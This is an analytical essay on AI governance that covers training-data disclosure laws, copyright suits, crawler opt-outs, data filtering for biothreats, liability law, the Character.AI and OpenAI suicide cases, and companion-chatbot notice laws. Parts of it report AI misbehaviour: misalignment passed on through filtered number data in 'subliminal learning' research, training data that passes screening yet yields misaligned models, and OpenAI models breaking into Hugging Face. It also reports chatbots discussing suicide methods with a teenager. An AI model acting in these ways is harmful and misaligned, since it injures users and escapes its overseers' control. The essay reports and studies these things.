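A publisher can lose its case because it does not know what a model was trained on. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot in the first dispute on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's highest court. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges in November that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He therefore considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible. His opinion does not bind the court. The Hungarian court referred the case before any training-data summary was due under EU rules, but a summary that names no websites would not have helped the publisher.

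A lawsuit can reveal much more. Three American authors filed *Bartz v. Anthropic* in August 2024, starting from public information. Anthropic had acknowledged using the Pile, an openly documented dataset that included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The court process then gave the plaintiffs access to internal records, which showed that Anthropic had also downloaded at least five million books from one pirate library, LibGen, and at least two million from another.

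In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without payment. He ruled the same for scanning books the company had bought, but not for building a permanent library of pirated copies. A few months later Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

So the money depended on how Anthropic acquired the books, not on whether it trained on them. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they bought or licensed their data, but a developer could truthfully answer "no" whether the data came from an ordinary public web page or a pirate library. The European template could reveal more because it calls for the names of large public datasets. But the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources now disputed in AI lawsuits appeared in the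 summaries it read.

Litigation also has gaps. The settlement came years after the downloads and covered only books with a standard identifier and a timely US copyright registration. An illustrator with unregistered drawings would have got nothing. Few authors can afford such a case alone, so its success depended on a large class of similar claims and on law firms willing to take the risk.

Some California legislators want to close the gap with a stronger disclosure law, AB 412, which would require developers to identify the registered works they trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the necessary information often does not exist and that developers cannot realistically get it. This objection is strong for photographs and web text but weaker for books, because the parties in *Bartz* compiled a list of nearly half a million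 registered titles once money was at stake.

### Whether crawlers respect opt-outs

European copyright owners could also use the disclosures to block a particular developer's crawler, the program that collects pages from websites. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, and for online works the reservation must be machine-readable. Most websites reserve the right with robots.txt, a small file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. To block one developer, the owner needs its crawler's name. The EU template asks for that name, which is one of the few items a website owner could act on the same day. Some companies, including Mistral, had left it out when the AI Accountability Lab checked in August.

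Even when a publisher knows a crawler's name, robots.txt is only a request. Creative Commons complains in *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission, that developers don't respect existing tools such as robots.txt and that there is no agreed standard for opting out. Measurements of compliance are more mixed. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the file on their university's websites and watched 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots obeyed mild restrictions more often than strict ones, and crawlers for AI search rarely checked the file at all. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI bots and so has an interest in the result, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024.

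These figures combine bots that collect training data with bots that fetch a page to answer a user's question, and the second kind seems to be the worse offender. *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, a study by Liu, Luo and colleagues that included a survey of 203 professional artists, found that many artists lacked the technical knowledge to use robots.txt, or did not control the file because their work was on someone else's platform.

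An opt-out also comes too late for anything a crawler has already copied, and it doesn't cover copies that other people have posted elsewhere. A publisher can have more success blocking crawlers at the network level, which doesn't depend on the crawler operator's cooperation, although a bot disguised as an ordinary browser may still get through.

### Discriminatory outputs

An employer choosing hiring software might read a disclosure to judge whether the product will discriminate. In Tech Policy Press' *What data was your AI trained on?*, defenders of AB 2013 say companies that use such tools cannot assess their legal exposure without some transparency. A list of data sources does little to help with this.

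Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, of which 100 concern a minority group. One developer leaves them as they are, so the group has a tenth of the influence on the model. Another counts each of the 100 examples nine times, so the two groups have equal influence. Both developers could publish the same list of sources. Shen and colleagues note that developers can make such corrections inside the training algorithm, which no current transparency rule covers. They conclude that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model.

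The developer can change the model's behaviour in later training, and the employer chooses which questions to ask it and what score gets an applicant an interview. None of this appears in the dataset. An auditor who wants to know how the system treats people has to give it matched applications and compare the results, or look at its real decisions.

Training data can still help explain a bad result. If a speech recogniser makes twice as many errors with one accent, it is sensible to check first for a shortage of recordings with that accent. To do that, an engineer needs a sample of the recordings or statistics for each accent. A statement that the data include audio from public sources is not enough.

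### Illegal images

Disclosure has worked best for images of child sexual abuse, but that disclosure was much fuller than either law requires. LAION-5B was a public dataset of links to more than five billion images, and the developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, used parts of it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of Stanford reported 3,226 entries that were suspected abuse images. Child-protection organisations helped confirm about a thousand by comparing their digital fingerprints with those of known images. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

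Thiel could do this because the links were public. With only a summary such as "images collected from the web", he would have had nothing to check. But publishing every link could also lead an abuser to the pictures. Giving child-protection bodies confidential access to the links would avoid that, and they could run the fingerprint check without anyone looking at the pictures.

Developers use the European template to report what they did to remove illegal content, so readers can at least see when a developer reports nothing. The AI Accountability Lab found that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child abuse images. A regulator could reasonably ask xAI about this omission, especially after Grok edited photographs of children to undress them. But cleaning the data would not have prevented those edits. A model that has learned what children look like and what nude adults look like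 may be able to combine the two, so developers also need safeguards on the finished system's output. Similarly, withdrawing a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it.

### Dangerous knowledge

A biosecurity specialist might want to know whether a model learned from papers on how to make a virus more transmissible. The summaries are no use for this. The EU template covers the removal of illegal content, but most such papers are legal. A more precise disclosure could be harmful if an attacker used it to find the papers worth reading.

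Changing the training data addresses the danger more directly. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats, using a list of suspicious terms to flag candidates and a small classifier model to select which of those to delete. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

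The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about biothreats, and they lost no measurable ability on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

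Such an attack needs little computing power. By the formula used for training compute, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 11 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed. An attacker's main difficulty would be collecting enough suitable text and knowing what to do with it. That would stop most amateurs, but probably not a government laboratory.

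Filtering also did not stop models from using dangerous information that the researchers supplied in the prompt. This is a bigger limitation now than it was in 2025, because today's models routinely search the web and read papers as they work. A capable model might also reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from general biology, which a filter can't remove without making the model useless to doctors. The experiment's models were too small to show how often that would happen.

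A follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), suggests that filtering can at least become more precise. It used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents reduced medical knowledge just as much and preserved more related knowledge. The method worked better on larger models, and for the largest it slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in compute would have.

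It is therefore much clearer how filtering would prevent harm than how disclosure would, but neither law requires filtering. A developer that filters voluntarily protects the public only from its own models, and an attacker can use a model from a developer that doesn't.

### What inspecting the data can miss

Even a regulator who could read every document in a training set could not be sure how the model would behave. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

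The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers trained a model to behave badly, had it write numbers, and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary open questions, such as a request for advice from someone who has had enough of their husband. Models trained on numbers from a normal source almost never did.

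The mathematics shows why the subject of the text doesn't matter. Suppose two models begin with identical parameters, and a small change *d* to the first model's parameters gives it a new trait. Its output on any prompt then differs from the second model's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how outputs change with the parameters. A small training step to make the second model imitate that output, with squared error as the penalty, changes its parameters by a positive multiple of *JᵀJd*. The inner product of this change with *d* is a positive multiple of |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. So the step never moves the second model away from the first, even when the output is only numbers.

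The argument applies only when the two models share a starting point, and the effect largely disappeared when they did not. It would therefore rarely arise from text written by people or by an unrelated model. But developers often train a new model on the output of an earlier one from the same family, and an inspector then learns more from knowing which model wrote the data than from reading it. The EU template includes a question about which models produced the synthetic data. This may be its most useful question for safety, although the answers are often vague.

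Someone could also deliberately manipulate training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Evidence for other levers

Defenders of disclosure accept most of these limits. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a lawyer who filed a brief against xAI calls transparency "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling". On this view, the summaries give courts, regulators, journalists and customers the evidence they need to use stronger levers. The Open Markets Institute, for example, says basic disclosures can help identify copyright concerns, bias and market concentration.

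Two of the cases above support this defence. Public knowledge of the Pile helped the authors sue Anthropic, and public access to LAION-5B let Thiel find the abuse images. But no disclosure law had required this openness. In both cases the dataset's creators had chosen to publish it in full, so outsiders could examine the contents. A paragraph on a company's website gives them much less to examine.

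The clearest use of the statutory summaries so far has been to enforce the duty to publish them. On 24 August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that had published no summary or had not answered its informal questions. The outcome of these requests is not yet known, and no payment to an author has been traced to a summary.

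The disclosures were also intended for consumers. California argues that people can use them to compare products, but that works only if the products differ. Shen and colleagues point out that most developers train on as much of the internet as they can, which leaves a customer who dislikes the practice with few alternatives. One exception is Bria, an Israeli image-generation company, which says in its summary that it used only licensed data, so a business worried about copyright could choose it.

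The incentives are a more serious problem. A developer that admits to using a pirate library invites a lawsuit like *Bartz*, while one that discloses nothing useful risks a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation in California. Shen and colleagues expect some companies to prefer the penalty. Others may disclose so broadly that nobody learns anything. After US food companies had to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried little risk. An AI developer can likewise write only that its data "may include" copyrighted material.

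False statements are hard to catch as well. US food regulators once tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The regulators could buy the food and measure it, but nobody outside an AI company can check a claim about its training data using only the finished model.

Narrower rules would give each user information they could act on. Authors could ask whether a title is in the dataset and get a yes or no, child-protection bodies could check image fingerprints in confidence, and regulators could inspect records of the dataset's sources. Developers would object to the cost and the risk of exposing trade secrets, but a yes-or-no search would reveal far less about a company's methods than the dataset itself. Auditors would occasionally need to check the search results against the real data, since a developer facing another $1.5 billion settlement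 would have a strong incentive to answer no falsely.

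## Liability for harm caused by AI

The fear of another $1.5 billion settlement gives AI developers a reason to avoid pirated books. Liability for injuries is meant to work the same way, through the prospect of paying damages.

### From an injury to a safer product

Deterrence depends on a long series of events. Someone suffers harm, and they or their family realise that an AI system contributed to it. They find a company to sue and prove that its fault, or a defect in its product, caused the harm. A court awards damages and the company pays. Other companies foresee this and spend more on safety.

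Suppose half of all victims recognise what happened, a fifth of those sue, half of those who sue win, and the winners collect in full. Companies then pay for 5% of the harm they cause. A company that cares only about money will buy a precaution only if the harm it prevents is at least twenty times its cost.

*Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) matched hospital records in New York with legal claims and found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. A job applicant rejected by a program may have even less chance than an injured patient of finding out why. A family whose child confided in a chatbot has a better chance of finding out what happened, because the conversations are often still on the child's phone.

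What the victim has to prove depends on the legal rule.

**Negligence** means failing to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes define this as skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. For example, a $1 million safeguard that removes a 1% chance of a $500 million accident prevents $5 million of expected harm, so leaving it out is negligent.

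Under **strict liability**, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which the law treats as abnormally dangerous. He wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI the same way.

**Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone. The defect may be a flaw in how that particular item was made, a flaw in the design, or a missing warning. Lawyers often call this liability strict, but in many American states a claimant who challenges a design has to show that a safer one was feasible, which is close to proving negligence.

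### Harms larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave this difficulty its usual name and modelled how it weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Take an AI company with $2 billion in assets whose model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm:

- expected harm: 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million a year
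- the most it can expect to pay: 0.1% × $2 billion = $2 million a year
- if victims can prove causation half the time: $1 million a year

The company therefore bears 1% of the cost of its risk. Halving the risk for $10 million a year would gain the public $50 million but save the company only $500,000, so the company has no financial reason to do it. Its savings would be the same even if the possible accident were ten times worse.

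The choice of legal rule also matters more when a company can't pay in full, as *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) discusses. Suppose halving the risk costs only $1.5 million and victims can always prove causation. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the company's expected payment from $2 million to $1 million, so it saves less than it costs. Under negligence, if courts regard the precaution as reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing, so spending $1.5 million saves $2 million. Strict liability is more generous to victims, but it can give a company that can't pay in full less reason to be careful than negligence does.

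In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Akey and Appel studied a US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9%. An AI developer could similarly limit its liability by putting its riskiest product in a subsidiary with few assets.

Limited ability to pay is less of a problem for large or highly valued companies, though none could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, and a highly valued laboratory could lose far more than the cash it holds.

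### Three repairs

Legal scholars and legislators have proposed several ways to make the company in this example bear more of the cost. The table shows the company's expected yearly payment under each, still assuming that claimants prove causation in half of cases unless the proposal changes the burden of proof.

| Repair | Expected payment per year | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | 1% |
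| Reversed burden of proof | $2 million | 2% |
| $16 billion of compulsory insurance | $9 million | 9% |
| Punitive damages, if near misses occur once a century | up to $11 million | 11% |
| Punitive damages, if near misses occur once a decade | up to $100 million | 100% |

**Punitive damages for near misses.** Courts normally award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish outrageous conduct. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using them to make companies pay for the risk of catastrophes too large to compensate. If a company caused a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster, it would pay for that risk as well as the harm.

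If such near misses happen once a decade, courts could close the gap in the example with punitive damages of about $1.98 billion each time, since 10% × 50% × $1.98 billion is $99 million a year. The company could just about pay that. If near misses happen once a century, the award would have to be nearly $20 billion, and the company would again be judgment-proof.

Weil concedes that the scheme deters large incidents only if the same risks also produce small, more likely ones. If a pathogen goes unnoticed until it has spread worldwide, there is no earlier case for a court to punish. Companies might also prevent the small incidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, for instance by withdrawing a model from the one product where its failures are visible while still using it internally. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes basing the award on how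 closely the two risks are correlated, so that a company gains little by reducing only the smaller one. This is sensible in theory, but a jury would have to estimate the correlation for an event that has never happened. If the jury's probability estimate is ten times too high or too low, the award will be too.

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face shows how this might work. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim with costs it could claim. A court would compensate it, then add punitive damages based on how likely the same failure was to have caused something far worse. US courts would need new law to do this, because they generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a break-in cost $10 million to clean up, a punitive award of $1.98 billion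 would be 198 times the compensation.

**Compulsory insurance** lets victims collect from an insurer. It can also make companies safer, if insurers charge less for safer practices. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that insurance improves a company's incentives if insurers can observe how careful it is. Otherwise, the company pays the same premium however it behaves and may become less careful. Insurance requirements can also exclude poorer companies whose activities would have been worthwhile.

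Some encouraging evidence comes from a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to insure against environmental damage, which made it harder for them to use bankruptcy to avoid paying for it. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower found that small producers' environmental records improved substantially under the rule. They also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, so displacement helped in this case.

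But wells leak in a limited number of ways, and insurers have seen most of them. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and the losses may be too large for them to cover. American nuclear power plants have one of the biggest liability pools in the world, at about $16 billion (the figure in the table), which would cover less than a sixth of the $100 billion accident. Some insurers are moving away from covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

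In a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed combining strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. These requirements would exempt small developers whose models are harmless, but someone would have to measure the capabilities. Insurance looks more promising for frequent, moderate harms, such as mistakes by AI agents that spend their users' money, because insurers would soon have enough claims to learn from.

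**Reversed burdens of proof** would require the company to show that it did not cause the harm. In the catastrophe example, this raises the expected payment only from $1 million to $2 million, because the company's lack of money limits the payment far more than the victims' lack of proof does. The effect is much larger for ordinary injuries. If a court would award $10 million for a death and the company can pay, making causation easy to prove raises the expected payment from $5 million to $10 million.

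But companies would also pay for harms they did not cause. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At the world's average suicide rate, about 9 per 100,000 a year, some 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year whatever the chatbot did. A company presumed responsible for all of those deaths would have good reason to turn away anyone who seemed depressed, including people it might have helped. A fairer rule would shift the burden only after the family had shown something specific, such as a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged the person to die.

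### What Europe kept and what it dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts could also have presumed, in some circumstances, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did.

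The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. If a company does not comply with a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

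The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and lost or corrupted personal data. A family whose child died after talking to a chatbot could therefore claim under it. It doesn't cover discrimination, or financial loss without other damage, so a rejected job applicant or a fraud victim has to rely on other laws. The withdrawn directive could have helped some of them. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable.

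Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue over defects. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their system, provided the developers publish enough about how it works. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

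### Two deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October.

Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that Character.AI argued, among other things, that product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software and not a tangible good. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. On that reasoning, a family can sue over missing age checks or a chatbot that pretends to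 be a person, but may have trouble suing over what a character said. In practice, design defects are hard to separate from speech because a language model's design largely consists of what it tends to say.

This ruling decided whether the claims could go forward, and no jury ever tested them. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were secret and that the filings contained no admission of liability. A private settlement can compensate a family years sooner than a trial, but other companies don't learn how much they might have to pay for such a death, and courts don't get an answer on causation. With some exceptions, judges have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and a death. Goldman (2025) warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against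 Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories of this kind might turn out to be "false hope" for claimants.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the question of causation more sharply. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November 2025 OpenAI denied that it had caused his death, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI that month over suicides and mental breakdowns.

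A jury in such a case has to decide what would have happened if the chatbot had behaved differently. The transcripts record exactly what the chatbot said, which is far better evidence than is usually available about influences on a teenager, but they can't show how he would have responded to a safer chatbot.

Both companies changed their products after being sued. As Garcia's case became public, Character.AI announced a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line. It later introduced a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Within five weeks it introduced parental controls, and in October 2025 it said a model update had reduced undesirable answers in conversations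 about mental health by 65 to 80%.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered. But press coverage was intense, regulators were investigating, and California was passing a law on companion chatbots, so the changes can't all be credited to liability. No one has measured whether the changes prevented deaths. Character.AI's age limit also depends on knowing users' ages. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a year after the limit took effect, state attorneys general claimed that 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts belonged to minors. Some of those accounts may have been inactive.

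### What claimants can collect from Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023.

Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company blamed its legal costs but said its business was unsustainable even without them. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It had spent $56.1 million on computing in eight months, according to figures from its chief executive's court declaration, relayed in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The company became judgment-proof mainly because it cost too much to run. Shavell's problem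 can therefore affect claims over a single death as well as a catastrophe, if the company is a startup that may not outlast the lawsuit.

An investment firm's new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the Character.AI app at auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly to license the technology. According to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month.

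The cash from the sales comes to about $44.7 million. Secured lenders are normally paid first from whatever secures their loans, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy. People with injury claims usually share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. If the company kept losing $8.5 million a month until the end of December and covered the losses with this cash, about $22 million would be left to pay more than $50 million in debts. A family that then won $10 million would get at most about $3.7 million. This rough estimate ignores legal fees, other claims and any cash the company already had.

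Families who settled in January may already have their money, but the terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Character.AI, Google or an insurer paid, or whether any instalments remain. Other families probably can't bring claims against the new owner, because Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such a sale generally leaves claimants with a share of the proceeds. The new owner can still be liable to future victims for harm it causes by operating the app.

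Parents who have not yet connected a child's injury with the app are at particular risk of going uncompensated. An early draft of the bidding rules would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, reports that the company removed that clause, although the judge rejected the states' other objections. Removing the clause helps only families who learn of their claims before the money is gone.

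A claimant's best chance of compensation may be Google, which the bankruptcy does not protect in the same way. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought Character.AI's founders back to work for it. That is more than fifty times what the app and the licence sold for at auction. Press reports at the time said that much of the money would buy out Character.AI's investors, who would not ordinarily have to return it to pay later victims. To win against Google, though, a family must show that Google was itself responsible for the harm, and Garcia's settlement did not decide that question.

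### Does the threat of a lawsuit make people safer?

AI liability is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, but economists have studied medical malpractice for decades. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared patients in the American military health system who could sue over negligent care with patients who could not. Active-duty members could not sue if they were treated at military hospitals, but their family members treated at the same hospitals could. All patients could sue if they were treated at civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber used the closure of hospitals on military bases to separate the effect of the legal rule from the effect of patients' choice of hospital.

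Doctors' immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of lawsuits had evidently led doctors to provide extra care that did little to prevent injuries. Chatbot companies could respond to liability in the same way, by displaying a helpline number at every mention of sadness to help their defense in court, even if this did little to prevent harm.

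Other evidence is more favourable to liability. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common in five states after they capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Frakes and Gruber studied patients in an unusual health system who could not sue at all, while Zabinski and Black studied hospitals that could still be sued, but for smaller amounts. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of liability depends on whether the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit is also a good way to avoid an injury.

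### Precautions no regulator has thought of

The main advantage of liability over the other levers is that it encourages precautions that regulators don't know about and so can't require. A company that expects to pay for injuries gains from any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids, including one its own engineers have just devised. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore objects to the view of van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

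A company that expects to pay damages for deaths has a reason to look for dangerous failures before outsiders hear of them. For example, ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations. A legislator in 2024 would probably not have thought to require a test of the safeguards at the two-hundredth message, but OpenAI could study its own logs.

This argument is much stronger for strict liability than for negligence. If nobody outside the company has thought of a precaution, a claimant is unlikely to persuade a court that reasonable care required it, so a company liable only for negligence can save money by leaving it out. Much of American law on AI injuries still requires proof of negligence or of a safer design. Liability can also discourage companies from investigating their products' dangers, because doing so creates documents that claimants can use against them. Courts can offset this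 by treating a failure to investigate as negligence in itself.

Even strict liability works only if the victim knows about the harm, the company responsible can be identified, and it can pay the damages. Self-driving taxi crashes meet all these conditions, since a crash is obvious, the car records it, and the operator is usually a large business. Deaths linked to chatbots meet most of them, although causation is difficult to prove and a startup may run out of money. Liability is also well suited to cases where an AI system gives a hospital patient the wrong dose.

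Many of the harms that led to other AI laws do not meet these conditions. Fake comments posted in large numbers mislead the public, but each reader loses too little to sue. A woman depicted in a sexual deepfake may be unable to find its maker or sue the website behind it. A fraud victim who heard a cloned voice may never learn which model produced it. If the fraudster ran an open-weight model on a private machine, its developer may have no logs, no contract with the fraudster and no way to withdraw the model. The threat of damages could then influence only the developer's original decision to release it.

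## Reminders that a companion chatbot is not human

The deaths that led families to sue chatbot companies also led states to regulate companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants. The most visible lever in these laws is a notice that the chatbot is not human, which is meant to prevent emotional dependence, isolation and, in the worst cases, suicide. The laws also require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

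### What the laws require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. Its reminder provision, *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires companies to tell users of every age, in speech or writing, that they are "not communicating with a human". It does not require companies to add that a chatbot has no feelings.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is narrower. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, required a reminder for every user at least every three hours. The final law requires these reminders only for users the company knows are minors. The company must notify adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, so someone who signs up for an AI girlfriend may never see a notice. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares California's law with newer ones, including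 Washington's.

| | New York | California | Washington (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders for adults | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | At the start, then every three hours |
| Reminders for minors | Same as adults | Every three hours, with a prompt to take a break | At the start, then every hour |
| Users who express suicidal thoughts | Reasonable efforts to detect them, then referral to crisis services | Referral, and a published protocol against harmful replies | Detection and referral, also covering eating disorders |
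| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Private lawsuits | Consumer protection law |

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve state laws on companion chatbots in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. All twelve require both a disclosure and a crisis protocol, and nine take effect in 2027. California has since gone further for children, with measures that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Coverage is still in dispute, and technology companies want state rules to exempt some of their key products (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*). No penalty under New York's law seems to have become public in its first year.

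### How a reminder is supposed to help

The simplest theory is that the notice corrects users who think they are talking to a person. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores gave a different explanation in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, where he suggested that people know the companion is an AI but start to treat it as human anyway, and that the notice interrupts their growing attachment. The governor's announcement, carried in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use", which suggests they might also work simply by making users pause.

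The notice will rarely interrupt a conversation. Under New York's law, someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening sees one notice a day and never reaches the one due at three hours. California's interval applies to "continuing" interactions, and Gluck points out that the law does not say how long a break must be to restart the count. A teenager in California who gave a false birth date may get no reminders at all.

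### Attachment among people who know

Few of the people researchers have studied mistake chatbots for humans. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, says that people in several studies formed strong attachments to chatbots they knew were not human. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI companions, quotes a participant who says "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seems to be nobody else. A reminder cannot give that person the company they need.

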